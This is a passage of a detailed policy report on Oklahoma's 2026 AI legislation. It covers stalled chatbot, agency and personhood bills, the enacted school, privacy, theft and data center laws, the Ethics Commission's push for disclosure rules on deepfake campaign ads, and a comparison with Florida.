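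Disclosure has a limited effect, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot usually knows that it is not a person and may confide in it for that reason. The bill's safeguards against self-harm were therefore more important than its disclosure requirement, but they would have been harder to enforce. The Attorney General would have had to judge whether a system's responses were good enough, while a missing disclosure is easy to spot.

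LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) dates the House committee substitute for SB 1521 to 15 April. The House passed its version 90–0 on 28 April, and the Senate read the House amendments the next day. At that point, SB 1521 was the closest of the four AI bills to becoming law.

### Limits on state agencies: HB 3545

HB 3545 would have regulated only the state government. Hoodline describes restrictions on real-time biometric surveillance, some automated classification of people, and deceptive deepfakes. For example, an agency could not have freely used cameras and face recognition to track people through a public place in real time. The bill would have banned some uses and allowed others under conditions.

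It also would have required an employee to review certain recommendations by an AI system before the agency relied on them. For example, if a system flagged an application for benefits as probable fraud, an employee would look at the file before the applicant lost anything. But this review may not help the applicant if the employee has hundreds of flagged files and a few minutes for each, and simply approves whatever the system recommends.

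The bill's third element was disclosure of AI use. This would have helped people contest mistakes, since someone who does not know that software influenced a decision has little reason to ask how the software worked.

HB 3545 passed the House 96–0 but had no recorded Senate hearing. It would have restricted state agencies more than Alonso-Sandoval's HB 3828 of 2024, which a Senate committee approved.

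The state agency bill's failure is the hardest of the four to explain. The bill put no direct duties on private companies, and Mitchell's warning about chatbots did not apply to it. Agencies may have objected to the extra work, or the Senate committee chair may have had other priorities.

### Personhood for AI: HB 3546

HB 3546 would have barred AI systems from legal personhood. A legal person can hold rights and duties in its own name, which means it can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Humans are legal persons, and corporations have been for centuries.

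The AI personhood bill would have changed little immediately, because Oklahoma does not treat AI systems as legal persons now. It was meant to prevent courts from later deciding on their own that an AI system may own a bank account or bring a lawsuit. A later Legislature could still have repealed it, since one Legislature cannot bind the next.

The practical argument for such a law is that a company might otherwise try to avoid paying for harm by claiming that its AI system acted independently. Air Canada tried a similar defense in a case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. Its website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. A rule against AI personhood would have made that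 defense even weaker in Oklahoma, though the Canadian tribunal rejected it without such a rule.

There is also a case for waiting, because legal personhood can be a tool for assigning liability, as it is with corporations. A state might one day want to grant a limited form of it to AI systems that hold insurance or funds to cover damage. HB 3546 would have required Oklahoma to repeal or amend a statute first, which is a small obstacle. Hoodline places the bill alongside similar laws in Idaho and Utah.

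Two House committees approved the bill in February, according to PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026), and the House passed it 94–2. Senator David Bullard, a Republican, was its principal Senate author, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists a House Democrat, Amanda Clinton, among its sponsors. A Senate committee reported the bill on 16 April, and it went onto the General Order on 21 April, the same dates as for HB 3544.

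HB 3544 threatened companies with penalties and drew criticism in the State Chamber's news outlet. HB 3546 would have cost businesses almost nothing, yet it stopped at the same point. Business opposition therefore does not seem enough to explain why both bills stalled.

### The Senate's last days before the deadline

HB 3544 and HB 3546 needed a Senate floor vote by 7 May, though in practice they had until 5 May. The Senate took up other House bills on 4 and 5 May, but neither of these two. According to the Oklahoma Senate's *Senate Journal* (2026), senators called up 20 House bills from the General Order on 4 May and passed them all. The journal for 5 May lists another 33, which also passed.

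Senate leaders were willing to take up other bills from the AI bills' sponsors. On 4 May they called up HB 3040, another House bill that Hamilton was handling, and HB 3462, one of Bullard's. Hamilton presided over the chamber for much of 5 May. Leaders were also willing to call bills that might not pass easily. HB 4191 passed on 5 May by 25 votes to 21, with the minimum number of yes votes it needed.

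On the morning of 6 May, only 13 of the 48 Oklahoma senators were present. Without a quorum, the Senate adjourned five minutes after its scheduled start and did not meet again until 14 May, after the deadline had passed. It could still take up bills by suspending its rules, and that day it voted 39–8 to suspend several of them for another House bill, HB 1370. Leaders could have tried the same for the AI bills if they had considered them urgent enough.

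SB 1521, by contrast, had already passed both chambers, and the Senate only had to deal with the House's amendments. Senators accepted House amendments to six other bills on 4 May and four on 5 May. One of those, SB 2045, came back from the House and cleared the Senate on the same day. SB 1521 had been waiting since 29 April, but the Senate did not take it up on either day.

SB 1521 could still have passed after the 7 May deadline, because the Senate was still accepting House amendments on 14 May, including those to SB 206, SB 248, SB 259 and SB 423. But on 21 June, more than three weeks after the constitutional limit for the session, LegiScan still listed the 29 April reading of the House amendments as the bill's latest status. The bill is also absent from the House's list of measures passed. It most likely died because the Senate never voted on the House's version.

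The journals for 4, 5 and 6 May contain no explanation for this, but they record motions and votes, not debate. A senator, normally the bill's author, has to move to accept House amendments. Hamilton may have chosen not to, perhaps because the House had turned his restriction on companion apps into a disclosure and safeguards bill. Or he may have wanted a vote that leaders did not schedule. If he disliked the House's text, he could also have asked for a conference committee to negotiate a new one. On 5 May the Senate requested one for SB 1546 but not for SB 1521.

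## The AI-related measures Oklahoma did enact in 2026

Governor Stitt signed at least five AI-related bills between March and May 2026, all after Trump's order. Only one, a law on AI in public schools, is mainly about AI. The other four deal with personal data, theft, electricity and groundwater. Eger's description of Oklahoma as holding back on AI regulation was based on the bills that had failed.

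"Holding back" fairly describes how Oklahoma treated AI products, because none of the five laws specifies how a company must build, test or label an AI model. It describes the state's treatment of data centers less well, since legislators imposed new costs on them by a unanimous final vote. AI was a minor subject of the session. The opening summary of a staff overview from the Oklahoma Senate (2026) covers Medicaid, property tax, the budget, childhood literacy and home insurance, but does not mention AI.

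### The schools law, SB 1734

Senator Seifried's SB 1734 created the Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act. According to BillSponsor's *Oklahoma Senate Bill 1734* (2026), the Senate passed it 42–0 on 23 March and the House passed it 89–0 on 6 May, a day before the deadline. Stitt approved it on 12 May.

Seifried argued in the Oklahoma Senate's *Senator Seifried Advances Bill Setting Guardrails for AI in Schools* that parents deserve to know how schools use AI and to decide whether their children take part. She thought the dangers of introducing children to AI could outweigh the benefits without safeguards in schools, and she wanted students to keep doing their own work. But she did not think schools could keep students away from AI completely.

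The *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) requires a teacher or other authorized school employee to direct any use of AI and review what it produces before anyone uses it in instruction, feedback, assessment or decisions. A teacher who has AI draft a quiz, for example, must read it before giving it to the class. School employees remain responsible for any decision that AI informs and cannot pass that responsibility to the vendor. The act does not require any district to use AI.

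Schools may not use AI as the primary basis for grading, discipline, placement, promotion, retention or other high-stakes decisions about a student. The rule on discipline generally applies to software that estimates whether a student had a chatbot write an essay, because most such detectors are themselves AI systems. These detectors make mistakes. Under the act, a school could investigate an essay because of a detector's result, but could not punish the student mainly because of it.

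The act does not define "primary basis". If a teacher lets software score 150 essays and reads none of them, the software is clearly the primary basis for the grades. If she skims each essay and almost always agrees with the software, the answer is less clear, and a parent would have trouble finding out how she graded.

The review requirement is also hard to apply to a live tutor. If the student in the earlier example uses her algebra assistant in class, it answers in seconds, so no teacher can read each reply first. Taken literally, the act would rule out such a tool. But it also defines "student-facing" tools as ones that give students AI-generated content, feedback or assistance, and requires them to suit the students' age. Those provisions would have little purpose if the act banned most of the tools they describe. So a teacher who supervises the session and can correct the assistant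 probably satisfies the act, though it would help if state officials confirmed this.

### What parents learn and can refuse

At least once a year, each district must give parents a written disclosure that identifies:

- all AI tools in use in the district;
- the companies that provide them;
- the categories of student data collected;
- the extent to which student data is shared;
- the educational purpose of each tool.

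The act requires a list covering the whole district, although Eger described this as a notice about how AI is used in a child's classroom. A parent might learn that some school in the district uses a particular AI tutor without learning whether her own child uses it. The list could also be long, and a cautious district might include its spam filter, because the act uses a federal definition of AI that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people.

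Parents can opt a child out of student-facing AI tools at any time, in writing. Schools may not penalize the student academically for this or withhold core instructional content. The opt-out does not cover a teacher's own use of AI to plan lessons or help grade the child's work.

That limit is a little odd given a small March 2026 poll of more than 350 likely voters that Oklahoma Business Voice commissioned. About 39 percent supported students' use of AI in class if the school approved it, a teacher supervised and parents knew, while 28 percent opposed it. Voters were evenly split, at about 28 percent each, on teachers' use of AI for planning, grading and paperwork. The act lets parents veto students' use of AI but not teachers' use, which had less support. Voters' first choice of safeguard was "keeping humans in charge of important decisions", which is close to the central rule of SB 1734.

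### Deadlines and enforcement

The act took effect on 1 July 2026, so districts must follow the state's rules from the 2026–27 school year. School boards have until the start of the 2027–28 year to adopt their own AI policies, which must name the people or roles responsible for approving tools, set out permitted and prohibited uses, and protect student data.

The local policies must also comply with guidance from the State Department of Education, but the act sets no deadline for writing it. The Legislature does not seem to have set aside money for this work. The Oklahoma Senate overview lists 33 items in the department's budget law, and none is specifically for AI. The department would presumably have to pay for the guidance out of the $18.3 million for its administrative and support functions.

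Enforcement is the weakest part of the act. The act sets no fines, gives parents no express right to sue, and does not require any agency to inspect schools. The State Board of Education may write rules to implement it, but does not have to. In practice, a parent's most direct remedy is to opt out, which does not stop a teacher from relying too heavily on AI to grade.

The act allows districts to use only AI tools that comply with student privacy laws and meet recognized security standards. It puts no direct duty on the companies that sell these tools, so a vendor whose product falls short could lose a district as a customer but would not be violating the act itself.

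Legislators accepted for schools much of what Maynard's HB 3545 would have required of state agencies, including human review and disclosure. The House passed both bills with no votes against, so opposition to those ideas seems unlikely to explain why the Senate didn't hear HB 3545.

### Consumer data privacy, SB 546

SB 546, by Senator Brent Howard, a Republican from Altus, is the enacted law that comes closest to regulating private companies' use of AI. Stitt approved it on 20 March. Oklahoma Farm Report's *Oklahoma House and Senate Adjourn Sine Die, Celebrate Major Policy Wins* (2026) says it will let Oklahomans see, correct, delete and get copies of their personal data, and opt out of its sale and of some targeted advertising.

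The law also lets people opt out of profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behavior, for example whether a borrower will repay a loan. State privacy laws of this kind usually limit the opt-out to decisions with serious consequences, such as those on credit, housing or jobs. The opt-out is the part of SB 546 that matters most for AI, because companies increasingly use AI to make or inform those decisions.

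SB 546 applies to businesses that process personal data, whether or not they use AI. A company that offers a companion chatbot could therefore have the same duties as a store that keeps its customers' purchase histories. A user might ask the company to delete months of intimate conversations, which is a meaningful right. But deleting them would not necessarily remove what a model had already learned from them, and it would not change how the chatbot talks to a teenager, so SB 546 is not a substitute for the two chatbot bills that stalled.

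### Theft and fraud, HB 3244

HB 3244 adds AI to criminal law as a means of committing certain theft offenses. Its author, Representative Steve Bashore, a Republican from Miami, Oklahoma, called retail theft, identity theft and fraud "a growing crisis" in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Enhanced Punishments for Retail, Identity Theft Signed into Law* (2026). He wanted the law to cover more of the techniques criminals use, particularly against minors and older people.

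Most of the law has little to do with AI. It clarifies when organized retail theft counts as a pattern of crime, for example when a group steals in two or more cities. The McCarville Report's *Enhanced Penalties for Organized Retail Theft, Identity Fraud Become Oklahoma Law* adds that the law covers offenses involving online or phone scams and raises penalties for repeat offenders. It took effect on 1 November.

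HB 3244 targets the criminal, as did HB 1364 of 2025 on sexual deepfakes. If a scammer cloned a grandson's voice to get his grandmother's bank details, prosecutors would charge the scammer, and the company that made the voice software would have no new duty to prevent the scam. HB 3244 also does not replace HB 3299, Hays's failed bill on the harmful use of a person's likeness, which also covered emotional and reputational harm.

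### Power for data centers, HB 2992

The Legislature was much firmer about the data centers that run AI. HB 2992, the Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act, deals with who pays when a data center needs new power lines or power plants. Utilities normally spread these costs across all their customers' bills, so households could end up paying for equipment that only one company needed.

The law applies to new data centers, cryptocurrency mines and AI computing facilities that add at least 75 megawatts of demand, according to BillTrack50. That is roughly the average demand of 50,000 Oklahoma homes. These customers must pay for the new wires, poles, substations and power plants they need, as Lee reported in *Oklahoma bill pushes grid costs to data center companies* (2026). *Ratepayer Protections Signed Into Law* says they must sign contracts to pay those costs over ten years.

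The law also requires electricity suppliers to create separate terms for large customers, which Oklahoma's two largest utilities were already doing when Stitt signed the bill, according to KGOU's *Stitt signs bill to prevent higher utility costs from data centers* (2026).

A developer who buys land for a qualifying project must also notify the neighboring landowners, the county commissioners and the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, within 60 days. The fine for missing the deadline is $1,500 a day. A developer 40 days late would owe $60,000, which is very little compared with the cost of a large data center. The rule may give residents some warning, but it matters far less than the payment requirement, because a company that values secrecy could afford to break it.

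The Oklahoma House of Representatives first passed HB 2992 by 92–2, according to its *House Advances Rep. Boles' Bill to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). The House's *OK Legislature Advances Data Center Ratepayer Protection Bill to Governor* (2026) reports that by final passage on 5 May, no one in either chamber was voting against it. Stitt signed it on 11 May, and it took effect on 1 July. He presented it as compatible with welcoming data centers, so long as they do their part to "cover the costs".

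### Water for data centers, SB 259

Howard also wrote SB 259, the Groundwater Modernization Act, with Representative Carl Newton, who wrote the 2025 deepfake bill. Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water, which then has to be replaced. The law bars data centers from using groundwater in open-air evaporative cooling or other systems that evaporate it without recirculation (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections*, 2026).

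SB 259 requires a data center seeking a groundwater permit to show that it will use a technology that consumes little water. Options include a closed loop, which recirculates the same liquid, and dielectric immersion, which submerges the computers in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. Closed-loop systems often need more electricity than evaporative ones, so complying with SB 259 may increase the amount of power a company must pay for under HB 2992.

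The cooling rule covers groundwater, so it may not stop a data center from evaporating water that a city draws from a lake. The rest of SB 259 is not limited to data centers. Water permit holders must report their use every year to the Oklahoma Water Resources Board, which will write rules on investigating waste and penalizing overuse. The Legislature gave the board $925,000 to carry out the law. Stitt signed SB 259 on 20 May, and it took effect on 1 November.

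### The five laws and the order's exemptions

| Law | Whom it binds | Duty on AI companies | Closest exemption in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1734 | Public school districts | None directly | Government use of AI; child safety |
| SB 546 | Businesses that process personal data | Yes, when they process Oklahomans' data | None |
| HB 3244 | People who commit theft or fraud | None | None |
| HB 2992 | Electricity suppliers and large power users | Yes, if they build large data centers | Data center infrastructure |
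| SB 259 | Groundwater users | Yes, if their data centers use groundwater | Data center infrastructure |

The exemptions limit only the proposed federal statute, so the Commerce Department could still list a law that fits one. But none of the five measures resembles the laws that the order requires Commerce to list. None of them makes a model alter truthful outputs. The disclosures in SB 1734 come from school districts, which generally cannot claim First Amendment rights against their own state, and the notice in HB 2992 concerns a land purchase.

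SB 546 is the most vulnerable to the order because it imposes duties on private companies and the order does not exempt privacy laws. Its best protection is that it covers data processing in general, so the federal government would have to stretch the definition of an AI law to include it. The White House's later assurance about consumer protection laws also helps, as long as the administration keeps to it.

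The data center exemption still lets Trump's advisers propose general permitting reforms. A federal law enacting such reforms could in principle override SB 259's cooling condition, though Congress has usually left control of groundwater to the states.

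## AI-made campaign ads and the move toward rules, February to December 2026

Term limits barred Governor Stitt from running again in 2026, and several Republicans competed for the nomination to succeed him. Before the June primary, political groups showed Oklahomans AI-made scenes of candidates doing things they had never done. Oklahoma did not require labels on these scenes or penalize groups for deceiving voters with them. A House bill addressed the problem, but the full House never voted on it.

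### Hays's bill, HB 3299

HB 3299 was Representative Neil Hays's new version of HB 3073, his 2024 bill on the misuse of a person's likeness. It kept the earlier bill's tests of consent and intent to harm, set misdemeanor and felony penalties, and added a disclosure requirement for political ads. A House committee approved it on 26 February, but House leaders did not bring it to a floor vote.

Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma continues to lack substantial guardrails for using generative AI* reports that Hays had heard the bill lacked the votes to pass, but nobody told him what members disliked about it. This is a little surprising, because the House had passed HB 3073 by 81–15 two years earlier, with 30 more votes than it needed. Voters had elected a new House since then, and the section on political ads may also have made members more cautious because they run ads themselves.

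Oklahoma Voice describes HB 3299 as a ban on making AI content with someone's likeness without permission. Hays said it would not have limited what people could create, only how they could use it as a weapon. His description is more accurate because of the bill's intent requirement. A fan who put a country singer's face on a birthday card without asking would have faced little legal risk. The requirement would have narrowed the bill much less in politics, because almost every attack ad is meant to hurt a candidate.

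After the spring's ads, more people called Hays about the bill, and he planned to reintroduce it in 2027. He expected some colleagues to change their minds if fake ads had hurt them during the campaign.

### The Clinton ad and other fakes

The best-known fake showed Mike Mazzei, a Republican candidate for governor and Stitt's former budget secretary, hugging Hillary Clinton. *Ethics Commission Weighs Options to Regulate AI in Election Ads* (Atoka County Times, 2026) reports that an outside group released the ad in May. *Will Oklahoma join more than 30 other states regulating AI in elections?* (Ramos, 2026) identifies the group as Make Oklahoma Great Again, a state-registered political action committee (PAC).

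The ad opens with a fake Clinton on a stage and a fake Trump pouting at a banquet table. A narrator accuses Mazzei of voting to take Oklahoma out of the Electoral College in favor of a national popular vote. Then Mazzei and Clinton hug while the narrator calls him a "Clinton lover, Trump hater". The claim about his vote is ordinary campaign material that a voter could check against the record. The hug never happened, but a viewer could easily take it for real footage.

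The group's filings with the Oklahoma Ethics Commission list $3.8 million spent on digital and print ads against Mazzei in the second quarter, according to the Tulsa Flyer. About $468,000 of that paid for mailers. For comparison, all Oklahoma campaigns together had spent $59.4 million on broadcast and digital advertising by 4 June. KGOU's *Oklahoma Ethics Commission, political leaders weigh future of AI-generated ads* reports that $34.2 million of that went to the governor's race.

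Mazzei's spokesman, Andrew Speno, blamed "Drummond's SuperPAC" for the ad, referring to Attorney General Gentner Drummond, a rival Republican candidate. The filings link the spending to Make Oklahoma Great Again, not to Drummond's campaign. The group's ads favored Drummond, often showing him as a heroic fighter pilot, but a PAC can support a candidate without his involvement.

Drummond was also a target. Focal News' *Oklahoma Ethics Commission Weighs AI Disclosure Rules After Deepfake Attack Ads* (2026) describes a fake image of him reading a pink diary with a Biden-Harris sticker, but does not say who made it. In May, Drummond sued Stitt, who became the best-known critic of AI ads in Oklahoma, along with the School Freedom Fund Oklahoma PAC and the conservative Club for Growth. Drummond accused them of working together on ads against him. One ad called him "America's Wokest RINO" (Republican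 in name only) as if Trump had said it.

Make Oklahoma Great Again's ad about Charles McCall, another candidate for governor, was harder to classify because it mixed parody with a claim of fact. McCall had released a real ad in which he chopped a banana in half as a warning to supporters of "sex changes for kids". The group answered with deepfakes of him with a banana in his pocket, called him "Banana Chuck" and accused him of secretly supporting such procedures for minors. A rule that exempts parody would have to deal with ads that also make factual claims.

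### Stitt threatens a special session

In May, after the legislature had adjourned, Stitt wrote on X that the Mazzei ad was "designed to deceive voters". He said he would "seriously consider" a special session to outlaw deceptive AI-made political content if such tactics continued. On 8 June, he told CNN that he was considering one.

He does not appear to have called it. At a National Governors Association meeting in Oklahoma City in late July, he was still asking for "some kind of regulation", and Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, agreed with him. On 18 September, *AI in political advertising unregulated in Oklahoma* (Pryor, 2026) reported that the state still had no rules as the November election approached.

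A special session might not have helped much. Oklahoma laws normally take effect 90 days after the Legislature adjourns, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote for an earlier date. Without that vote, even a law passed in mid-June would have taken effect too late for the Republican runoff on 25 August. Legislators also had little reason to think they would agree in June on something the House had declined to vote on in the spring.

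### The Ethics Commission starts on a rule

The Oklahoma Ethics Commission, which writes and enforces the rules for state campaigns, was already looking at the problem. The governor, the attorney general, the chief justice and the leaders of the two legislative chambers each appoint one of its five members. On 5 June, the commission voted to begin writing a rule on AI in political ads.

Speno said the Clinton ad was the reason for the meeting. But Lee Anne Bruce Boone, the commission's executive director, traced it to mailers that commissioners had discussed a couple of months earlier. The mailers dealt with four officeholders, only two of whom were running in 2026. Elected officials, campaign representatives and members of the public had complained. The commission had taken up the matter before the Clinton ad, which probably made it more urgent.

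Commissioners differed on how strict to be. The chair, Justin Meek, wanted a draft "as stringent, limiting and prohibitive as possible", according to Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma ethics agency to consider regulating use of AI in political campaigns*. Vice Chair Adam Weintraub saw nothing positive in using AI for campaigning. He liked the idea of required disclosure and was curious about Maryland's ban. Howard Johnson, at his last meeting, wanted requirements for how large a label's text is, how long it stays on screen and how fast an announcer may read it.

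The Oklahoma Ethics Commission's slides for that day, *Special Commission Meeting* (2026), give five samples of possible language. The table below applies them to the Clinton ad and to a fake of an official who is not running for office, such as two of the people in the mailers.

| What would require a label | Time limit | Clinton ad | Official not running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any synthetic media in political messaging | None | Yes | Yes, if it counts as political messaging |
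| Materially deceptive media meant to harm a candidate and deceive voters | 90 days before an election | Yes, if the commission proves intent | No |
| Synthetic media meant to influence an election or raise contributions | None | Yes, if the commission proves intent | Only if it had that purpose |
| Deepfakes that impersonate candidates | 120 days before voting, if the candidate holds no office | Yes | No |
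| Altered depictions made without consent to injure a candidate or influence an election | 90 days before an election | Yes, if the commission proves intent | Only if it was meant to influence an election |

All five could cover the Clinton ad, which came out less than 90 days before the 16 June primary. They differ mainly in what the commission would have to prove and in how they treat people who are not candidates. Two would not cover half the officeholders whose mailers started the discussion.

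The commission also had to decide what counts as synthetic. Its staff presented definitions that HB 1364 had added in 2025 to Oklahoma's criminal law on private sexual images. Under them, synthetic content includes material that algorithms have "significantly modified or generated", whether or not the algorithm is AI. That breadth could be useful because an editor could put Mazzei and Clinton in the same picture by hand and mislead voters just as much. Speno said in Ponca City Now's *Oklahoma Ethics Commission adding guardrails on artificial intelligence in campaign ads* that Mazzei's campaign did not use AI and would "just copy and paste graphics". But a definition that covers ordinary editing could require a label on an ad whose maker had only brightened a photo.

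Some campaigns were already labeling AI material voluntarily. A spokesman for Chip Keating, another candidate for governor, said the campaign had disclosed every use of AI in its ads.

### The rulings on Hawaii's and California's laws

The main legal obstacle to a rule is the First Amendment, which protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. It also protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. To ban political deepfakes, a state therefore generally needs a compelling reason beyond the fact that they are false, and it must restrict no more speech than necessary.

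In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law, which Oklahoma Voice describes as a ban on misleading or reckless altered election content that showed people saying or doing things they never did. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, was among the plaintiffs. The case shows that a ban based on harm to a candidate is hard to write, because satire about politicians often uses invented words and scenes and may well lose them votes.

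In August 2025, California lost in court over two laws on deceptive content. One made large platforms block or label deceptive election content. The judge found that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The other law restricted people who distributed deceptive content, and it failed on free-speech grounds. Oklahoma Voice attributes the defeat to federal rules for online platforms, which is correct for the first law, while the Oklahoma Ethics Commission cites the First Amendment, which is correct for the second.

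The commission warned that judges in these cases had objected to vague or overbroad definitions, restrictions based on speculative harm to a candidate's chances, burdens on satire and parody, and laws that let too many people sue. Judges seemed more open to rules against concrete harms, such as voter deception or intimidation. By that standard, Hays's HB 3299 was legally vulnerable, at least where it applied to politics, because it combined criminal penalties with a test of harmful intent.

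The commission's two presentations on AI, in June and August, do not mention Trump's December 2025 order. The legal risk they discuss comes from the courts.

### Why the commission preferred disclosure

By August the commission was leaning toward labels on AI-made ads. The Oklahoma Ethics Commission's slides for 13 August, *Regular Commission Meeting* (2026), argue that campaigns already have to make many disclosures, such as naming who paid for an ad. A label adds information without stopping anyone from speaking. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which upheld federal disclosure rules 8–1 while striking down limits on corporate political spending.

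The comparison is good but incomplete. Courts may be more skeptical of a label saying that a scene never took place than of a line identifying who paid for an ad, because the label makes the speaker undercut his own message. At an earlier stage of the California case, the judge objected to a rule requiring satire to carry a label so large that it filled the screen. The commission also acknowledged in its June slides that the two rulings dealt partly with compelled speech. A modest label therefore seems much safer than a ban, though it could still be challenged.

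In the August count, 31 states regulated political deepfakes, up from six in January 2024, and 28 of those required disclosure. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans deceptive ones all year. The June slides gave a total of 36 states with rules, which several news stories repeated, but the slides' own breakdown adds up to only 30.

The August slides compare disclosure laws in Washington, Michigan, Wisconsin, Oregon and Utah. All five states impose civil liability, and Michigan also imposes criminal liability. The slides cover Washington in the most detail. A candidate shown in an unlabeled fake can sue there, and labeling the fake is a defense. The slides also cite Washington's win against Meta over the state's political advertising rules. But that case was about what platforms must disclose about the ads they sell, so it does not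 show that a court would uphold a labeling requirement for synthetic media.

Two of the June sample labels would have made the sponsor state that the events in an ad did not occur. None of the three versions staff suggested in August does. One reads "This advertisement contains AI-generated content." A viewer who saw that line under the Clinton ad might conclude that AI had only supplied the banquet hall or cleaned up the sound. The August wording is easier to defend in court, but it is less likely to correct a viewer who believes the event happened.

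In August, staff also left open whether to include still photos, mailers and text messages, whether the label should be spoken or written, and whether to exempt memes, news reports and content made by volunteers. The commissioners took up the constitutional issues on 10 September, and Ramos (2026) reported in *Oklahoma Ethics Commission inches toward disclosure rules around AI political messaging* that they were moving closer to a disclosure rule.

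### Objections to disclosure

Some critics think disclosure does too little. In an NPR report, *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, Jackson (2026) raised the possibility that rules in Michigan and other states make no difference to what people see. A labeled ad can still run, and a voter may remember an image such as a hug but forget the disclosure in small print. Labels could also make unlabeled fakes more convincing if viewers assume that anything without a label is real.

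According to Focal News, critics of the Oklahoma proposal fear that it could discourage legitimate uses of AI in campaigns. A legislative candidate with little money might use AI to remove traffic noise from a video. If that required the same label as a fabricated hug, the candidate might avoid the tool, or voters might see so many labels that they ignored them. A rule limited to realistic depictions of events that never happened would avoid most of this problem.

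Enforcement would be difficult under either approach. Campaign finance reports show who paid for an ad but not how it was made, so the commission would depend heavily on complaints. Its rules normally keep complaints and investigations confidential, so voters might not learn before election day that anyone had challenged an ad. A fine after the election would not change the result, and a group that can spend $3.8 million against one candidate could treat a small fine as a cost of advertising.

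Julia Kirt, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told the Tulsa Flyer that her biggest worry was new rules without the capacity to enforce them. The commission hopes to use AI to free some staff time for other work. Its August slides propose a system that would flag high-risk transactions in campaign finance reports for an employee to check, though this system would not help staff determine whether a video is real.

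The commission writes rules only for state officers and employees, campaigns for state office and campaigns on ballot questions. Statutes govern local campaigns, and federal law governs the financing of races for Congress. A new ethics rule would probably not cover a fake of a mayoral candidate unless the Legislature also acted. Bruce Boone expected to work with legislators for reasons like this.

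### The rule before the commission in December

In November the commission set a hearing on its proposed changes for 3 December at the State Capitol. *Oklahoma Ethics Commission sets public hearing date for proposed rules changes* (Ramos, 2026) described one of the changes as a new rule limiting the use of "synthetic media" in politics. Focal News, an unsigned local source, described the proposal on 4 December as a disclosure requirement for candidates and their supporters. "Limiting" could also suggest a partial ban, but a disclosure requirement fits the direction of the September meeting. Focal News does not mention a penalty, though the commission's rules can carry civil penalties.

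At the December meeting, commissioners also considered a code of conduct for elected officials, which Weintraub proposed and which could extend the commission's enforcement beyond campaign finance (Ramos, 2026, *Oklahoma ethics commission considers new code of conduct for public officials*). Focal News reported that, as of 4 December, the commission had not scheduled a final vote on the AI rule.

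The commission sends the rules it has adopted to the governor and the Legislature on the second day of the session, which in 2027 will be 2 February, according to the Oklahoma Ethics Commission's *Rules/Laws*. If the commissioners have not agreed by then, the rule will probably have to wait until 2028. Bruce Boone warned in August that some commissioners might want a stricter rule than others and that they might not agree.

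The rule does not need the Legislature's approval. According to a presentation from the Oklahoma Senate, a rule takes effect unless the Legislature disapproves it, and the governor can veto the disapproval. The Legislature may also repeal or change the rule later by majority vote. News reports made adoption sound harder than it is. KGOU wrote that the Legislature could amend the rule before approving it, and the Tulsa Flyer wrote that ethics rules need the "buy-in" of lawmakers.

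The Hays and Maynard bills died because leaders did not schedule votes, but an ethics rule becomes law if leaders do not schedule a vote. To block the rule, opponents would need majorities in both chambers to vote openly against labeling fake ads, and then the governor's agreement or enough votes to override a veto. KGOU doubted that there would be political will for new rules, since legislators can benefit from AI ads themselves, but that serious problem for a bill is a smaller one for an ethics rule.

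Under Article 29 of the Oklahoma Constitution, rules take effect unless the Legislature disapproves them during the session. A synthetic media rule that the commission submits in February would therefore take effect by about the end of May 2027. That would be too late for the governor's race that prompted the rule, but in time for the 2028 legislative elections.

### Plans for the 2027 session

Legislators can also act without the commission, and some want more than disclosure. Representative Jim Olsen, the Republican who chaired the House Elections and Ethics Committee in 2026, said he would start with disclosure and probably add a prohibition later. He thought legislators should do their job and let the courts rule on any challenge. Olsen's support matters because Senator Rader's campaign deepfake bill stopped in that committee in 2024.

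Hays plans to refile HB 3299, which could give the House another starting point, and Maynard also wants to revive his bills. All 101 House seats and half the Senate seats were on the ballot in November, so support in 2026 is only a rough guide to support in 2027.

Stitt leaves office in January, and his successor will be able to veto a law on AI ads or protect an ethics rule from the Legislature. Drummond and Mazzei, the Republicans who met in the August runoff, had taken different positions. Drummond promised legislation that "bans the manipulation of AI" and said voters needed to see the authentic person in an ad. Taken literally, his proposal would go well beyond requiring a label and face the same constitutional problem as Hawaii's law. Mazzei, the target of the best-known fake, said everyone needed to deal with AI "appropriately and respectfully" and with facts, but did not commit to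 a ban or a disclosure rule.

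## Other states that slowed down, and Republican-led states that did not

*Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026), a national Associated Press story, named Florida and Utah as Republican-led states that had held back, and Eger built on it by adding Oklahoma. But the story was mainly about states that had gone ahead with regulation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, told Levy that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that some of the sponsors were Republicans.

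"Held back" also covers quite different events. In Florida, one House leader refused to take up a bill that the Senate had twice passed almost unanimously. In Utah, House leaders shelved a bill after the White House attacked it, but the Legislature passed other AI laws within weeks.

### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted what he called an AI Bill of Rights, which Senator Tom Leek, also a Republican, sponsored as SB 482. The bill would have required a parent's consent for minors to use a companion chatbot, according to *AI Governance*, a summary from Florida State University's law school.

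A February version of the bill (Florida Senate, 2026) also lists parents' right to supervise and limit their children's use of AI, and everyone's right to know whether they are communicating with a human or a chatbot. WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights' as it remains halted* (2026) reports that the bill includes a right to know whether a political ad contains AI-made material, rules on the unauthorized use of people's likenesses, and a ban on state contracts with AI firms tied to countries such as China and Russia. Oklahoma legislators spread similar ideas across three bills, HB 3544, HB 3299 and SB 1734.

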